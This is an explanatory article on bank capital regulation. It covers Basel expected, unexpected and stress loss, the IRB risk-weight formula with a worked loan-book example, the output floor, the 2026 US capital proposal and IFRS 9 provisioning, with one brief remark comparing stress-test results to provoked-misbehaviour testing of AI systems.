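# Expected loss, unexpected loss and stress loss in bank capital rules, and what the division implies for measuring AI misbehaviour

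## Expected, unexpected and stress loss on one loan book

Bank regulators work with three measures of what a bank may lose on its loans. Expected loss is the average loss that a set of loans will produce over a period, usually a year. Unexpected loss is the gap between that average and a much larger loss that the bank has only a small, stated probability of exceeding. Stress loss is what the bank would lose in a particular bad scenario, such as a deep recession with falling house prices, and it has no assigned probability. Banks use expected loss to price loans and make provisions for bad debts. Supervisors derive minimum capital from unexpected loss. They also use stress loss to help set an additional capital buffer, which a bank may use up in bad times if it accepts limits on dividends, share buybacks and bonuses.

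The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, sets the international standards. These have no legal force until national authorities write them into law, with variations. The Committee built the division between expected and unexpected loss into its capital rules with Basel II, issued in 2004, and kept it in the current framework, Basel III.

### How a bank loses money on loans

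A bank lends money that it has mostly borrowed from depositors and bondholders. When a borrower defaults, the bank recovers what it can, often by selling collateral, and loses the rest. The Basel Committee's *Credit Risk Modelling* (1999), a survey of practice at 20 large banks, describes the usual measure of that loss as the amount owed at default minus the present value of later recoveries, net of collection costs. This measure counts a loss only when a borrower defaults, but some banks also count the fall in a loan's value as the borrower's credit worsens.

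A bank forecasts such losses from three estimates. The probability of default (PD) is the share of borrowers with a given credit grade that the bank expects to default within a year. The exposure at default (EAD) is the amount those borrowers will owe when they default, including what they are likely to draw from credit lines before then. The loss given default (LGD) is the share of that amount the bank will fail to recover.

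Take a bank that has lent $1 billion to 1,000 firms, $1 million to each. The firms have a PD of 1%, the LGD is 45%, and the loans have an average maturity of 2.5 years. In an average year ten firms default, owing $10 million between them, and the bank loses 45% of that. In the notation of the Basel rules:

EL = PD × EAD × LGD = 0.01 × $1 billion × 0.45 = $4.5 million

The maturity of the loans does not affect this one-year figure, but it matters for capital because a longer loan has more time to deteriorate.

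Recoveries tend to be poorer in a recession, when collateral sells for less, so the Basel Committee requires banks that estimate their own LGD to use a figure that reflects downturn conditions. It uses the same figure in the expected-loss formula, which makes expected loss in the Basel sense somewhat higher than the statistical average, as the Committee notes in *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005). (IRB stands for internal ratings-based, the approach under which banks supply their own estimates of risk.) The illustrative book uses 45% as both the average and the downturn LGD, so the two measures of expected loss are equal.

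### Provisions, capital and risk-weighted assets

A provision, or allowance, is an amount that a bank deducts from the book value of its loans for credit losses it has not yet realised. The deduction reduces reported profit when the bank makes it, so some of the loss appears in the accounts before any particular firm has failed. Accounting standards determine how large provisions must be, and their "expected credit loss" is a different number from Basel expected loss.

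Capital is funding that takes losses before depositors and ordinary lenders do. A bank lends its capital out along with its deposits, so "holding" capital does not mean keeping cash in a vault. A bank with more capital has financed a larger share of its loans with money whose providers bear the first losses. *Definition of capital in Basel III* (2019), from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the Committee, ranks common equity tier 1 (CET1) as the highest grade because it absorbs losses immediately when they occur. CET1 consists mainly of shares and retained profits. Tier 2 capital, which may include debt with a maturity date, absorbs losses when the bank fails, before depositors and general creditors do. A smaller category, additional tier 1, sits between CET1 and Tier 2 and counts with CET1 as "Tier 1".

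Supervisors express capital as a percentage of risk-weighted assets (RWA), which are the bank's exposures scaled by how risky they are. A $100 loan with a risk weight of 50% counts as $50. RWA also include amounts for market risk, the risk of losses on traded assets, and for operational risk, such as fraud or system failures. The Basel Committee's *Calculation of minimum risk-based capital requirements*, a chapter of its current rulebook, requires a bank to have at all times CET1 of at least 4.5% of RWA, Tier 1 capital of at least 6% and total capital of at least 8%.

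### The loss distribution

The bank in the example will almost never lose exactly $4.5 million. If it could run the same book, with the same quality of borrower, for many thousands of separate years, most years' losses would be close to the average or slightly below it. A few years would have losses several times the average, and very few would have losses larger still. The loss distribution is the curve that shows how often losses of each size occur, and these rare large losses form its long right tail. The probability that losses exceed a given amount is the area under the curve to the right of that amount.

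The rules use two points on the curve: the average loss, $4.5 million, and the loss that the bank exceeds in only one year out of a thousand, which risk managers call the value-at-risk at a confidence level of 99.9%. Unexpected loss is the difference between the two. If provisions or revenue cover the average and capital covers the unexpected loss, the bank has a 99.9% chance of staying solvent through the year, at least as far as credit losses are concerned. The value-at-risk is not the worst possible loss, because in the remaining one year out of a thousand the loss exceeds it by an unspecified amount.

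In the 1999 survey, the Basel Committee found that practitioners also used "unexpected loss" for the standard deviation of losses, which measures how widely yearly losses scatter around their average, and then set capital at some multiple of it. The Basel rules use the term for the gap between expected loss and a high percentile of losses. According to the Basel Committee, banks know that unexpected losses will occur now and then but cannot know when or how large they will be.

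The one-year horizon and the 1-in-1,000 threshold are both choices. Banks in the 1999 survey mostly used one year, partly because a bank needs about that long to raise new capital or act to limit its losses. In their internal calculations, banks often picked a probability of failure to match the credit rating they wanted. For an AA rating this was about 0.03% a year, stricter than the 0.1% that the Basel Committee later adopted. Nobody has a thousand years of loan data, so banks have to estimate the 1-in-1,000 loss with a model, and the estimate is only as good as the model. At the time of the survey, the Committee doubted whether anyone could estimate losses so far out in the tail with acceptable precision, since defaults are infrequent and useful data would have to span several credit cycles.

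Knowing the average does not help much with the tail either. If the 1,000 firms failed independently, the number of defaults would be within a few of ten in most years. But a recession pushes many firms towards default together. The Committee's 2005 note sketches two loan books with the same expected loss. Yearly losses swing widely with the economy in the first, which could be loans to large companies, and stay close to the average in the second, which could be small loans to households. The first book needs more capital, which a bank could not tell from expected loss alone.

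### Why the rules keep expected and unexpected loss apart

The Basel Committee treats expected loss as a cost of doing business. Some borrowers default every year, and a bank can forecast the average loss with reasonable confidence and charge for it. On the illustrative book, the bank needs an average of $4.5 million a year in interest just to cover losses from defaults. Because this cost recurs, the Committee expects banks to meet it as they go along, through loan pricing, provisions and write-offs.

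That does not work for peak losses. The risk premium in a loan's interest rate may absorb some unexpected losses, but in the Committee's view the market will not support prices high enough to cover all of them. A bank that tried to charge every borrower for a once-in-a-thousand-years loss would presumably lose them to a competitor, so banks need capital to cover the rest.

The Committee rejected the loss of the entire book, here $1 billion, as a basis for capital because such a loss is highly unlikely and holding capital against it would be economically inefficient. Capital that a bank does not need for losses could finance profitable investment instead. But the less capital a bank has, the more likely it is to fail to pay its own debts. The Committee resolved this trade-off by setting a low but nonzero frequency of bank insolvencies that supervisors will accept, then calculating the required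 capital from it.

In its drafts up to the third consultative paper for Basel II, the Committee required capital for all losses up to the threshold, including expected loss, and let banks count their provisions against the expected part. It then decided to require capital only for unexpected loss, on the condition that banks show they have adequate provisions for expected loss. The rule in force, the Basel Committee's *IRB approach*, likewise provides that risk-weighted assets address unexpected losses and leaves the comparison of expected losses with provisions to a separate chapter. The condition is essential because, if a bank has no provisions or revenue to cover the average loss, that loss uses up some of the capital meant for the tail, and the 99.9% confidence level no longer holds.

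### A loss with a story

Stress losses come from a different procedure, which uses an adverse scenario. The Basel Committee's guidelines *Stress testing* (2026) define this as "severe but plausible" economic and financial conditions, significantly worse than a baseline, and call for a narrative explaining how the scenario captures the risks in question.

In its 2026 stress test, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, estimates the losses, revenues and capital of 32 large banks under a severely adverse scenario. In that scenario, set out in *2026 Stress Test Scenarios* (2026), investors abruptly lose their appetite for risk. Share prices fall about 58% in three quarters, unemployment climbs from 4.5% to a peak of 10% in the third quarter of 2027, house prices drop 30% and commercial property prices drop 39%.

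To find the stress loss on the illustrative book, an analyst would estimate how many of the 1,000 firms would fail in such a recession and how much less the bank would recover from each. The analyst would not need to know how likely the recession is. The calculation of unexpected loss starts from a probability, one in a thousand, and solves for the loss, so the two numbers are hard to compare. A stress loss may be smaller or larger than the 1-in-1,000 threshold, depending on which scenario the supervisor has chosen.

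The stress scenario also changes from year to year. According to the Federal Reserve's (2026) account of its June 2026 stress test, US output fell 7.8% from peak to trough in the 2025 scenario and 4.6% in the 2026 one, although unemployment peaked at 10% in both. A bank's stress loss can therefore change from one year to the next even if its loans stay the same. Some of this variation is deliberate. The Federal Reserve generally makes scenarios harsher when the economy is expanding or asset prices have risen, so that the tests do not add to the swings of the credit cycle. It states that the scenarios are not forecasts.

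Figueres, Montero Prieto and colleagues (2025) tried something close to working out a scenario's probability afterwards in *A framework to assess the severity of adverse scenarios in EU-wide stress tests*, published by the European Central Bank. One of their methods measures how far they must shift the shocks in a statistical model of the economy away from the baseline to reproduce the scenario, on a scale from 0.5 (no shift) to 1 (a very large one). The European scenario of 2023 scored about 0.93 and that of 2025 about 0.90, which would make 2025 slightly milder. Another method, which compares the path of output in each scenario with the bad outcomes likely under the same financial stress, ranked 2025 as more severe, so even the order of the two scenarios depends on the method. They warn against confusing severity for the economy, which the scores describe, with damage to banks, since a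 shock such as a rise in interest rates can hurt the economy while increasing what banks earn on their loans.

A stress scenario shows how a loss comes about, which a point on a loss curve does not. The Committee's guidelines also describe a reverse stress test, in which a bank starts from its own failure and looks for scenarios that could cause it. This can reveal weaknesses that do not appear in past data, but like other stress tests, it does not estimate how often the scenarios would occur.

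Supervisors use stress losses mainly to set capital above the minimum. In the Basel Committee's *Buffers above the regulatory minimum*, the basic layer above the minimum is a capital conservation buffer of CET1 equal to 2.5% of RWA. It is the same for every bank and takes the CET1 level from 4.5% to 7%. A bank in this range still meets the minimum and may carry on lending, but it must retain part of its earnings. The share is 40% just below 7% and rises in steps to 60%, 80% and finally 100% once CET1 is at or below 5.125%. A bank at 5.5% may therefore pay out at most a fifth of its earnings in dividends, share buybacks and discretionary bonuses. The Basel Committee kept the limits mild at the top of the range because it expects banks to enter the buffer from time to time and did not want the market to treat 7% as a new minimum. In the United States the stress test determines the size of each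 large bank's buffer, while European supervisors use their stress tests to set a non-binding level of capital.

Developers and testers of AI systems also measure both how often a system misbehaves in ordinary use and what testers can get it to do when they try to provoke misbehaviour. People often quote the two results as if they were one number, but the first is a frequency and the second, like a stress loss, depends on the conditions the testers chose.

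## How the Basel internal-ratings formula sets capital for unexpected loss

A bank cannot observe its own 1-in-1,000 loss, so the Basel Committee provides a formula that calculates it from the bank's estimates about its borrowers. Only banks with their supervisor's approval may use this internal ratings-based (IRB) approach. All of them estimate their borrowers' PDs, and those on the advanced version also estimate LGD and EAD. The Committee set the rest of the formula, including the 99.9% confidence level and how far borrowers are assumed to default together. Banks without approval use the standardised approach, in which supervisors prescribe risk weights by type of borrower.

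### From one firm's default to a bad year

The Committee based the formula on a model of default that the economist Robert Merton published in 1974. In that model, a firm defaults if, on a fixed date, its assets are worth less than the amount it owes. Merton treated the change in the value of the assets as a random number with a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. Measured in standard deviations from its average, such a number has a 1% chance of falling below −2.33, so a firm with a PD of 1% defaults if the change over the year is below that threshold. Merton calculated a firm's probability of default from its assets and debts. The Committee instead infers the threshold from the PD that the bank reports, so the bank does not need to know what the firm's assets are worth.

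In the Basel rules, N(x) is the probability that a normally distributed variable with mean zero and standard deviation one is at most x. Its inverse, G, turns a probability back into a value of x. For the firms in the illustrative book, the default threshold is G(0.01) = −2.326.

These thresholds do not reveal how many firms will fail in the same year. Oldrich Vasicek, a mathematician who worked on credit risk, extended Merton's model to a whole loan book by splitting each firm's result into a part that all firms share and a part of its own:

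result = √R × Z + √(1 − R) × E

Z, the systematic factor, represents the state of the economy and is the same for every firm. E is the firm's own good or bad luck. Both are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation one, and the square roots give the result the same distribution. R is the asset correlation, which measures how closely the results of any two firms move together. If R were zero, the economy would have no effect on defaults, and if R were one, all firms with the same PD would default together or not at all. The Committee's rules give the illustrative firms an R of 0.193, so √R is 0.439 and √(1 − R) is 0.898.

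Once the state of the economy is known, only the firms' separate fortunes remain random, and each firm defaults with this probability:

conditional PD = N[(G(PD) − √R × Z) / √(1 − R)]

The Committee sets Z at −3.090, the value that the economy falls below in one year out of a thousand. For the illustrative firms, the number in the square brackets is (−2.326 + 0.439 × 3.090) / 0.898 = −1.079, and N(−1.079) is 14.0%. In such a year about 140 of the 1,000 firms default instead of the usual ten. With an LGD of 45%, the bank loses $63.1 million.

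The same calculation for milder years shows the shape of the loss distribution:

| How bad the year is | Z | Share of firms that default | Loss on the book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle year (half of all years are worse) | 0 | 0.5% | $2.2 million |
| Only 1 year in 10 is worse | −1.28 | 2.5% | $11.2 million |
| Only 1 year in 100 is worse | −2.33 | 7.3% | $32.9 million |
| Only 1 year in 1,000 is worse | −3.09 | 14.0% | $63.1 million |

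In the median year the bank loses only half of the $4.5 million average, because a few very bad years pull the average up. Correlation between defaults causes nearly all of this skew. If the 1,000 firms failed independently, even the 1-in-1,000 year would bring only about 21 defaults and a loss of about $9.5 million.

### Why a loan's charge can ignore the rest of the book

The bank can run this calculation one loan at a time. Each $1 million loan has an expected loss of about $63,100 in the 1-in-1,000 year, and the bank adds these amounts up. In most credit risk models, by contrast, a loan's contribution to the 1-in-1,000 loss depends on the bank's other loans, since a loan to a shipping company adds more risk to a book full of shipping companies than to one full of dentists.

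Gordy's *A Risk-Factor Model Foundation for Ratings-Based Bank Capital Rules* (Federal Reserve working paper, 2002; journal version, 2003) proved that a loan's capital charge can be independent of the rest of the portfolio only if a single systematic factor accounts for all the correlation between borrowers and no loan makes up more than a tiny share of the portfolio. Risks specific to each borrower then average out, so the state of the economy alone determines the bank's loss.

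The Basel Committee wanted charges of this kind because it thought most banks and supervisors would find it too complex to account for each portfolio's composition. It chose the single-factor model for this reason and said the choice did not express a preference for that model over others. Banks may use any model for their internal risk management.

This simplification can make the formula misstate the risk of a loan book that does not meet Gordy's conditions. Suppose the bank had lent its $1 billion to ten firms, $100 million to each, with the same PD and LGD as before. The formula would yield the same capital, but two defaults would cost the bank $90 million, more than the $63.1 million. Two or more of the firms would default in about one year out of 235 if they failed independently, and more often if their defaults were correlated. The formula also does not lower the capital requirement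 for a bank that spreads its loans over many countries and industries. The Committee calibrated it to well-diversified banks and left concentrated ones to "Pillar 2", the part of the framework in which supervisors review each bank individually.

### Correlation, recoveries and maturity

The Committee sets the asset correlation with another formula. For loans to companies, R lies between 0.12 for the riskiest borrowers and 0.24 for the safest:

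R = 0.12 × w + 0.24 × (1 − w), where w = (1 − e^(−50 × PD)) / (1 − e^(−50))

With a PD of 1%, w is 0.393 and R is 0.193. The correlation R falls as PD rises because the Committee concluded, from default data held by supervisors in the G10 group of large economies, that weaker firms' defaults tend to depend more on their own circumstances and less on the economy. The Committee also found that correlation increases with firm size, though it said the evidence was not completely conclusive. The rules lower R by up to 0.04 for firms with annual sales below €50 million. The current Basel rules also require banks to multiply R by 1.25 for loans to regulated financial firms with assets of at least $100 billion and to unregulated financial firms of any size.

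For loans to households, the Committee chose correlations that approximately reproduced both the capital that large banks' own models assigned to such loans and the past losses that supervisors had recorded. It arrived at 0.15 for mortgages and 0.04 for credit cards and similar revolving credit. Because these correlations partly reflect what banks already believed about their own risks, the formula cannot serve as an independent check on those beliefs.

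The correlation makes a large difference to capital. The table shows the formula's results for $1 billion of each type of loan, all with a PD of 1% and an LGD of 45%. The loans to firms and banks have a maturity of 2.5 years.

| Borrowers | R | Capital |
|---|---|---|
| Credit-card customers | 0.04 | $13.8 million |
| Home buyers | 0.15 | $45.1 million |
| Firms with sales of €5 million or less | 0.153 | $57.9 million |
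| Firms with sales of €50 million or more | 0.193 | $73.9 million |
| Banks with assets of at least $100 billion | 0.241 | $94.4 million |

Expected loss is $4.5 million in every row.

The conditional PD reflects a very bad year, but the formula makes no comparable adjustment for recoveries. The Committee considered a function that would convert an average LGD into a downturn LGD, similar to the one for PD. It decided against this because banks' methods of estimating LGD were still developing, and told banks to estimate the downturn figure themselves. The severity of the assumed recoveries therefore depends largely on the bank's judgement, whereas supervisors set the severity of the default rate. Capital is proportional to LGD, so if the bank raised its downturn estimate from 45% to 55% of the amount owed, its capital requirement would rise by $16.4 million.

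The last element is maturity, which matters because longer loans have more time to lose value as the borrower's credit worsens. To put a number on this effect, the Committee used a commercial type of credit model that values loans at market prices. It calculated the 1-in-1,000 loss for a grid of borrower grades and maturities and then fitted a smooth curve to the results. The effect is strongest for good borrowers, who have more room to fall. The full formula for the capital requirement K, as a share of the exposure, is:

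K = [LGD × N(G(PD) / √(1 − R) + √(R / (1 − R)) × G(0.999)) − PD × LGD] × (1 + (M − 2.5) × b) / (1 − 1.5 × b)

M is the maturity in years, and b = (0.11852 − 0.05478 × ln(PD))². The first term in the square brackets is the loss in the 1-in-1,000 year, and the second is expected loss. For the illustrative book, unexpected loss is $63.1 million − $4.5 million = $58.6 million. With a PD of 1%, b is 0.137, and the maturity adjustment for loans of 2.5 years is 1.26. Capital is therefore $73.9 million, or 7.39% of the loans. The same book would need $58.6 million if the loans ran for one year, because the adjustment would then equal one, and $99.2 million if they ran for five.

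Banks turn K into risk-weighted assets (RWA) by multiplying it by the exposure and by 12.5, the reciprocal of the 8% minimum capital ratio. The book has RWA of $923 million, and 8% of that is $73.9 million again. This agrees with the Basel rulebook's table of illustrative risk weights, which lists about 92% for a company loan with these inputs.

### Taking expected loss out of the charge

The Committee's drafts of the formula did not subtract expected loss. Banks objected that they would have to cover it twice, once through loan pricing and provisions and again through capital. In October 2003, after consulting on its third draft of Basel II, the Committee proposed subtracting expected loss, and the final text of June 2004 did so.

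Removing expected loss lowered RWA, so the Basel II text allowed for a scaling factor to broadly maintain the overall level of minimum capital. The Basel Committee's best estimate of this factor, after allowing for the removal of expected loss, was 1.06. On the illustrative book, the factor would add $4.4 million to the capital requirement, which is close to the $4.5 million of expected loss only because of the numbers chosen for the example. The Committee abolished the factor in its 2017 revision of Basel III.

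To make sure that banks provide for expected loss, the rules require each IRB bank to compare its total eligible provisions with its total expected loss. If provisions are lower, the bank deducts the difference from its capital. Under Basel II, half of the deduction came from Tier 1 and half from Tier 2, but under Basel III all of it comes from CET1.

Suppose the bank has made provisions of $3 million against its expected loss of $4.5 million. It must deduct the $1.5 million shortfall from CET1. If its CET1 was $80 million before the deduction, it falls from 8.67% to 8.50% of RWA. The bank gains nothing by delaying its provisions, because making the missing provisions would reduce its profit, and therefore its CET1, by the same $1.5 million before tax, but would also remove the deduction.

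The treatment is less generous when provisions exceed expected loss. Suppose the bank has provisions of $11.2 million, which is $6.7 million more than expected loss. It may count the excess as Tier 2 capital only up to 0.6% of its credit RWA, about $5.5 million, and the remaining $1.2 million does not count. The extra provisions have already reduced CET1, the highest-quality capital, by $6.7 million before tax, so the bank loses more CET1 than it gains in Tier 2. Accounting rules can force this on a bank because they may require provisions for a longer period than the one year that Basel expected loss covers.

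Loans that have already defaulted need a separate rule. Their PD is 100%, which makes both terms in the square brackets equal to LGD, so the ordinary formula would require no capital. The Committee wanted some capital against these loans because recoveries are uncertain and can fall short on many loans at the same time. For a defaulted loan, K is the downturn LGD minus the bank's best estimate of its loss under current conditions, or zero if that difference is negative. If the ten firms that default in an average year owe $10 million, the downturn LGD is 45% and the bank's best estimate of its loss is 40%, the bank needs $0.5 million of capital, plus provisions for the $4 million it expects to lose.

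### The standardised approach

Under the standardised approach, a bank does not estimate PD or LGD. Basel II bases a company's risk weight on its external credit rating, from 20% for those rated AA− or better to 150% for those below BB−. Firms without a rating generally get 100%. If none of the 1,000 firms has a rating, the illustrative book has RWA of $1 billion and needs $80 million of total capital, slightly more than under the IRB formula.

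This method does not explicitly separate expected from unexpected loss. The bank calculates no Basel expected loss, so its provisions cannot fall short of one. The bank subtracts provisions against particular bad loans from the exposure before applying the risk weight. General provisions, which cover losses not yet traced to particular loans, may count as Tier 2 capital up to 1.25% of credit RWA. If the $11.2 million were all general provisions, all of it would count, compared with the $5.5 million that an IRB bank may recognise.

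Prescribed weights also take little account of risk differences within a category. The unrated book has a 100% risk weight whether its PD is 0.5% or 2%, while the IRB formula would give it 70% at the lower PD and 115% at the higher. A standardised bank can therefore move its lending from safer firms to riskier ones, which pay more interest, without holding more capital. Risk weights based on banks' own estimates remove this incentive, but they only work if the estimates are honest and reasonably accurate.

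### Whether 99.9% means one year in a thousand

In its 2005 note, the Basel Committee concedes that a confidence level of 99.9% may seem rather high and gives two reasons for it. Tier 2 capital does not absorb losses as well as Tier 1, and the high level also protects against errors in banks' estimates of PD, LGD and EAD and other uncertainties in the model. The Committee did not say how much of the margin was for each purpose. It chose 99.9% as a prudent setting, so a bank that meets the minimum may have a chance of failure well above 0.1%.

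Even if the model is right, the figure covers total capital, part of which may be debt that absorbs losses only when the bank fails. The CET1 minimum for the illustrative book is 4.5% of RWA, or $41.5 million. If provisions cover the expected loss, default losses alone would use up that amount in about one year out of 290.

Errors in the inputs weaken the claim much further. If the firms' true PD were 2% instead of 1%, with the same correlation, the bank would lose more than $63.1 million in about one year out of 150. If the PD were right but the true correlation were 0.25 instead of 0.193, the bank would lose more than that in about one year out of 370. The correlation is especially hard to estimate because defaults cluster only in recessions, and most default records cover few recessions. The formula also assumes a normal distribution. If extreme years were more common than that distribution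 implies, the 1-in-1,000 loss would be larger.

Supervisors cannot establish the true frequency of losses above the threshold by counting how often banks exceed it. Twenty years without such a loss at one bank is almost no evidence, since the probability of this is 98% if the true frequency is one in a thousand a year and 82% if it is one in a hundred. Looking at many banks at once does not help much. If they all depend on the same systematic factor, as in the Committee's model, they will tend to exceed their thresholds in the same year, so a hundred banks observed for ten years are much closer to ten observations than to a thousand.

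Researchers can, however, test the inputs, for example by checking whether different banks assign the same risk to the same borrowers. The Basel Committee did this in *Analysis of risk-weighted assets for credit risk in the banking book* (2013). It first used supervisory data on more than 100 large banks to examine why their average risk weights differed so much. It attributed up to three quarters of the variation to real differences in the riskiness of the banks' assets, and the rest to differences in the practices of banks and supervisors.

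For a more direct comparison, the Committee then asked 32 banks in 13 jurisdictions to rate the same hypothetical portfolio of governments, banks and companies. The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier than others but disagreed on the level of risk (PD and LGD). The Committee calculated how far a 10% capital ratio would move if a bank replaced its own risk weights with the group's median. The ratio would move by less than one percentage point for most banks, but by as much as two in either direction for the most extreme. Two banks with the same loans could therefore report noticeably different capital ratios. The exercise could not show which bank was right, because there were no actual defaults to check the estimates against and the median could itself be too low.

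Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig compared banks' estimates with actual defaults in *The limits of model-based regulation* (2016), using loan-level data from Germany. Banks there began to adopt the IRB approach in 2007 and moved their loan portfolios to it in stages. For some years the same bank had some loans under the IRB approach and others under the standardised approach, so the researchers could compare the two groups under the same economic conditions. Actual default rates on IRB loans were between 0.5 and 1 percentage point higher than the PDs that banks reported. Loans that banks made under the IRB approach had higher default and loss rates than loans under the standardised approach but significantly lower risk weights.

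Banks also charged higher interest on the IRB loans. Behn, Haselmann and Vig infer from this that the banks knew about extra risk that was missing from the PDs they reported to supervisors. This is hard to explain as honest error. The sample period included the financial crisis, when defaults would have exceeded long-run averages under any method, but the comparison with standardised loans in the same years makes it unlikely that the crisis explains the whole gap. The study covers one country in the first years of the regime, so the size of the error may differ elsewhere.

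An error of this size would leave the illustrative book substantially undercapitalised. If the bank reports a PD of 1% when the true figure is 1.5%, it holds $73.9 million of capital when the formula would require $84.5 million. With a true PD of 2%, the requirement would be $91.9 million, and the bank would hold a fifth less than it needs. The bank would calculate expected loss from the same incorrect PD, giving $4.5 million instead of $9 million, so comparing expected loss with provisions would not reveal the problem.

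### The output floor

In its 2017 revision of Basel III, the Basel Committee responded to doubts about the models by setting minimum values for banks' estimates of PD and LGD. It also stopped banks from using their own LGD estimates for loans to large companies and other banks. To limit how far the models can reduce capital, it introduced an output floor, which requires a bank's total RWA to be at least 72.5% of what it would be under the standardised approaches. The Committee planned to phase the floor in from 50%, and after a pandemic delay its timetable runs to 2028.

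If the illustrative book were the bank's only business, the floor would be $725 million, below the $923 million from the formula, and would have no effect. But if the bank reported a PD of 0.5%, the formula would give RWA of $696 million, and the floor would raise them to $725 million, increasing the capital requirement from $55.7 million to $58 million.

The floor therefore limits the gain from underestimating risk but does not correct the estimates. A bank that reports a PD of 1% when the true figure is 2% is far above the floor, so the floor does not affect it. The floor also treats a bank with dishonestly low PDs the same as one whose borrowers really are that safe. Once the floor applies, neither bank's requirement changes with its PDs. This restores some of the incentive to take on riskier loans, which the IRB approach was meant to remove.

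### The US proposal to drop the models

US authorities have proposed going further. The largest US banks must currently calculate their capital requirements under two frameworks and comply with the stricter one, according to *Regulatory Capital* (2026), a bulletin from the national bank supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. One framework is a standardised approach, and the other, the "advanced approaches", relies on internal models. In effect these banks already have an output floor of 100%, because their models can raise their requirement above the standardised level but not lower it below.

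On 19 March 2026, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation proposed to abolish the advanced approaches and replace both calculations with a single "expanded risk-based approach". Banks would no longer use their own models to set capital for credit risk. The prescribed weights would distinguish more finely between loans than the current standardised ones, for example by a mortgage's size relative to the value of the house, a household's repayment history and a company's creditworthiness. Banks could still use internal models for market risk with their supervisor's approval (Jones Day, *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework Part III*, 2026). Banks outside the two largest size categories could choose to adopt the new approach.

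If the agencies adopt the rule, the IRB formula will no longer play any part in setting minimum capital for large US banks. Those banks will still have to cover unexpected losses, but the requirement will not be based on a calculation of the 1-in-1,000 loss on their loans. The agencies expected the proposals to reduce requirements for large banks modestly (OCC, 2026). Jones Day (*US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework Part I*, 2026) put the reduction in CET1 requirements for the two largest categories of bank at about 4.8%, or $42.1 billion, but this estimate includes changes to the leverage ratio and the stress tests.

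The direction has changed since July 2023, when the agencies first tried to adopt the 2017 Basel package. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) reports projected increases in CET1 requirements of 16% for the banks affected by the 2023 plan and 9% for the largest banks under a revised 2024 plan. All three versions respond to the same international standard, so much of the difference between them comes from how strictly the agencies set the weights.

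Banks broadly support the 2026 proposal but dispute some of its details. Portfolio's *Lazít a Fed* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes a disagreement over credit lines that a bank may cancel at any time, such as unused credit-card limits. Banks currently hold no capital against these lines. Under the proposal, they would have to hold capital as if customers had drawn 10% of the unused amount. Banks say this could force them to offer less credit, while regulators reply that banks may not cancel the lines in a crisis. The dispute is about exposure at default, the input that depends on what banks and their customers would do in bad times.

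Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, has also sued over the proposal. It accuses Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, of secretly meeting the heads of large banks to manipulate the rules. In November 2026 the Federal Reserve asked the court to dismiss the case as premature because the rules were still pending (Perera, 2026, *Fed Says Better Markets' Capital Rule Bias Suit Is Premature*).

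Bowman told Congress on 1 December 2026 that the Federal Reserve expected to finalise the rules shortly. Schroeder (2026), in *Fed set to finalize ‘Basel’ bank capital rules by end of year*, reported that she expected a vote before the end of the year. On 2 December the rules were still a proposal, and the advanced approaches remained in force.

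## How IFRS 9 and CECL set provisions for expected loss

The provisions that Basel rules compare with expected loss come from accounting standards. Banks in most countries outside the United States follow IFRS 9, a standard of the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB). US banks follow the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) rules on current expected credit losses (CECL). The boards wrote these rules in response to the financial crisis of 2007–09, and both sets of rules require banks to provide for losses on loans whose borrowers are still paying on time.

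### The incurred-loss rule

Before that, a bank could make a provision only when it had evidence that a loss had already occurred, such as a borrower losing a job or missing payments, or collateral falling in value. A bank that expected ten of its 1,000 firms to fail next year, but saw no sign of trouble yet, could not in principle provide for those failures. However, *Expected-Loss-Based Accounting for Impairment of Financial Instruments* points out that the requirement for objective evidence limited managers' ability to manage earnings through provisions, for example by setting aside too much in good years and releasing the excess in bad ones.

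During the crisis, many observers thought banks had recognised losses "too little, too late", according to BIS's *The new era of expected credit loss provisioning* (2017). Late provisions mislead investors about what the loans are worth. Banks also have to make them in a recession, when they are short of capital and may respond by lending less. The BIS article cites Beatty and Liao, who studied 1,370 US banks between 1993 and 2009 and found that recessions reduced lending more at banks that took longer to recognise losses.

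In April 2009 the Financial Stability Forum, a group of national financial authorities and international bodies, recommended that the two boards reconsider the rule. The IASB published its replacement, IFRS 9, in 2014, and it took effect in 2018. FASB published CECL in 2016, and the largest listed US companies began adopting it in 2020. The boards agreed that banks should provide for future losses but disagreed about how many years of losses to include when a loan is first recorded.

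### The three stages of IFRS 9

IFRS 9 sorts loans by how far their credit risk has risen since the bank made them. BIS's *IFRS 9 and expected loss provisioning* (2017) sets out the treatment of each stage:

| Stage | Loans | Provision | Interest income calculated on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Credit risk has not risen significantly | 12-month expected credit loss | Full loan balance |
| 2 | Credit risk has risen significantly | Lifetime expected credit loss | Full loan balance |
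| 3 | The loan is credit-impaired, for example after a default | Lifetime expected credit loss | Balance minus provision |

The old rule broadly covered only the loans now in stage 3, as the European Systemic Risk Board noted in *Financial stability implications of IFRS 9* (2017). The reform therefore mainly affects healthy loans and those that have become riskier but have not defaulted.

A credit loss under IFRS 9 is the present value of the payments a bank is owed minus the present value of those it expects to receive, discounted at the loan's original interest rate. Late payment counts as a loss even if the borrower eventually pays everything. If a firm repays $1 million one year late on a 6% loan, without extra interest, the bank has lost about $57,000.

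The 12-month figure is the probability that a loan defaults within 12 months multiplied by the whole loss from that default, however long the loss takes to arrive. It therefore differs from the cash the bank expects to lose over the next year. If a firm fails in month 11 and the bank needs three more years to sell the collateral, the final shortfall still counts in full. Counting only one year of defaults is a simplification, which the BIS article describes as a proxy for the losses a bank expected when it made the loan.

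### The test for a significant increase in credit risk

A bank decides between stages 1 and 2 by comparing the risk of default over the loan's remaining life with the risk it estimated at the start. Under the IASB's text of the standard, the comparison covers the probability of default (PD) and leaves out the size of the loss. A mortgage can therefore move to stage 2 even if the house would cover the whole debt. The comparison is also relative. A firm that had a PD of 3% when it borrowed stays in stage 1 as long as its PD is still 3%, while a firm whose PD has risen from 0.3% to 2% will probably be in stage 2 despite being the safer borrower. The bank charged the first firm for its risk from the start, but it set the second firm's interest rate when that firm looked much safer.

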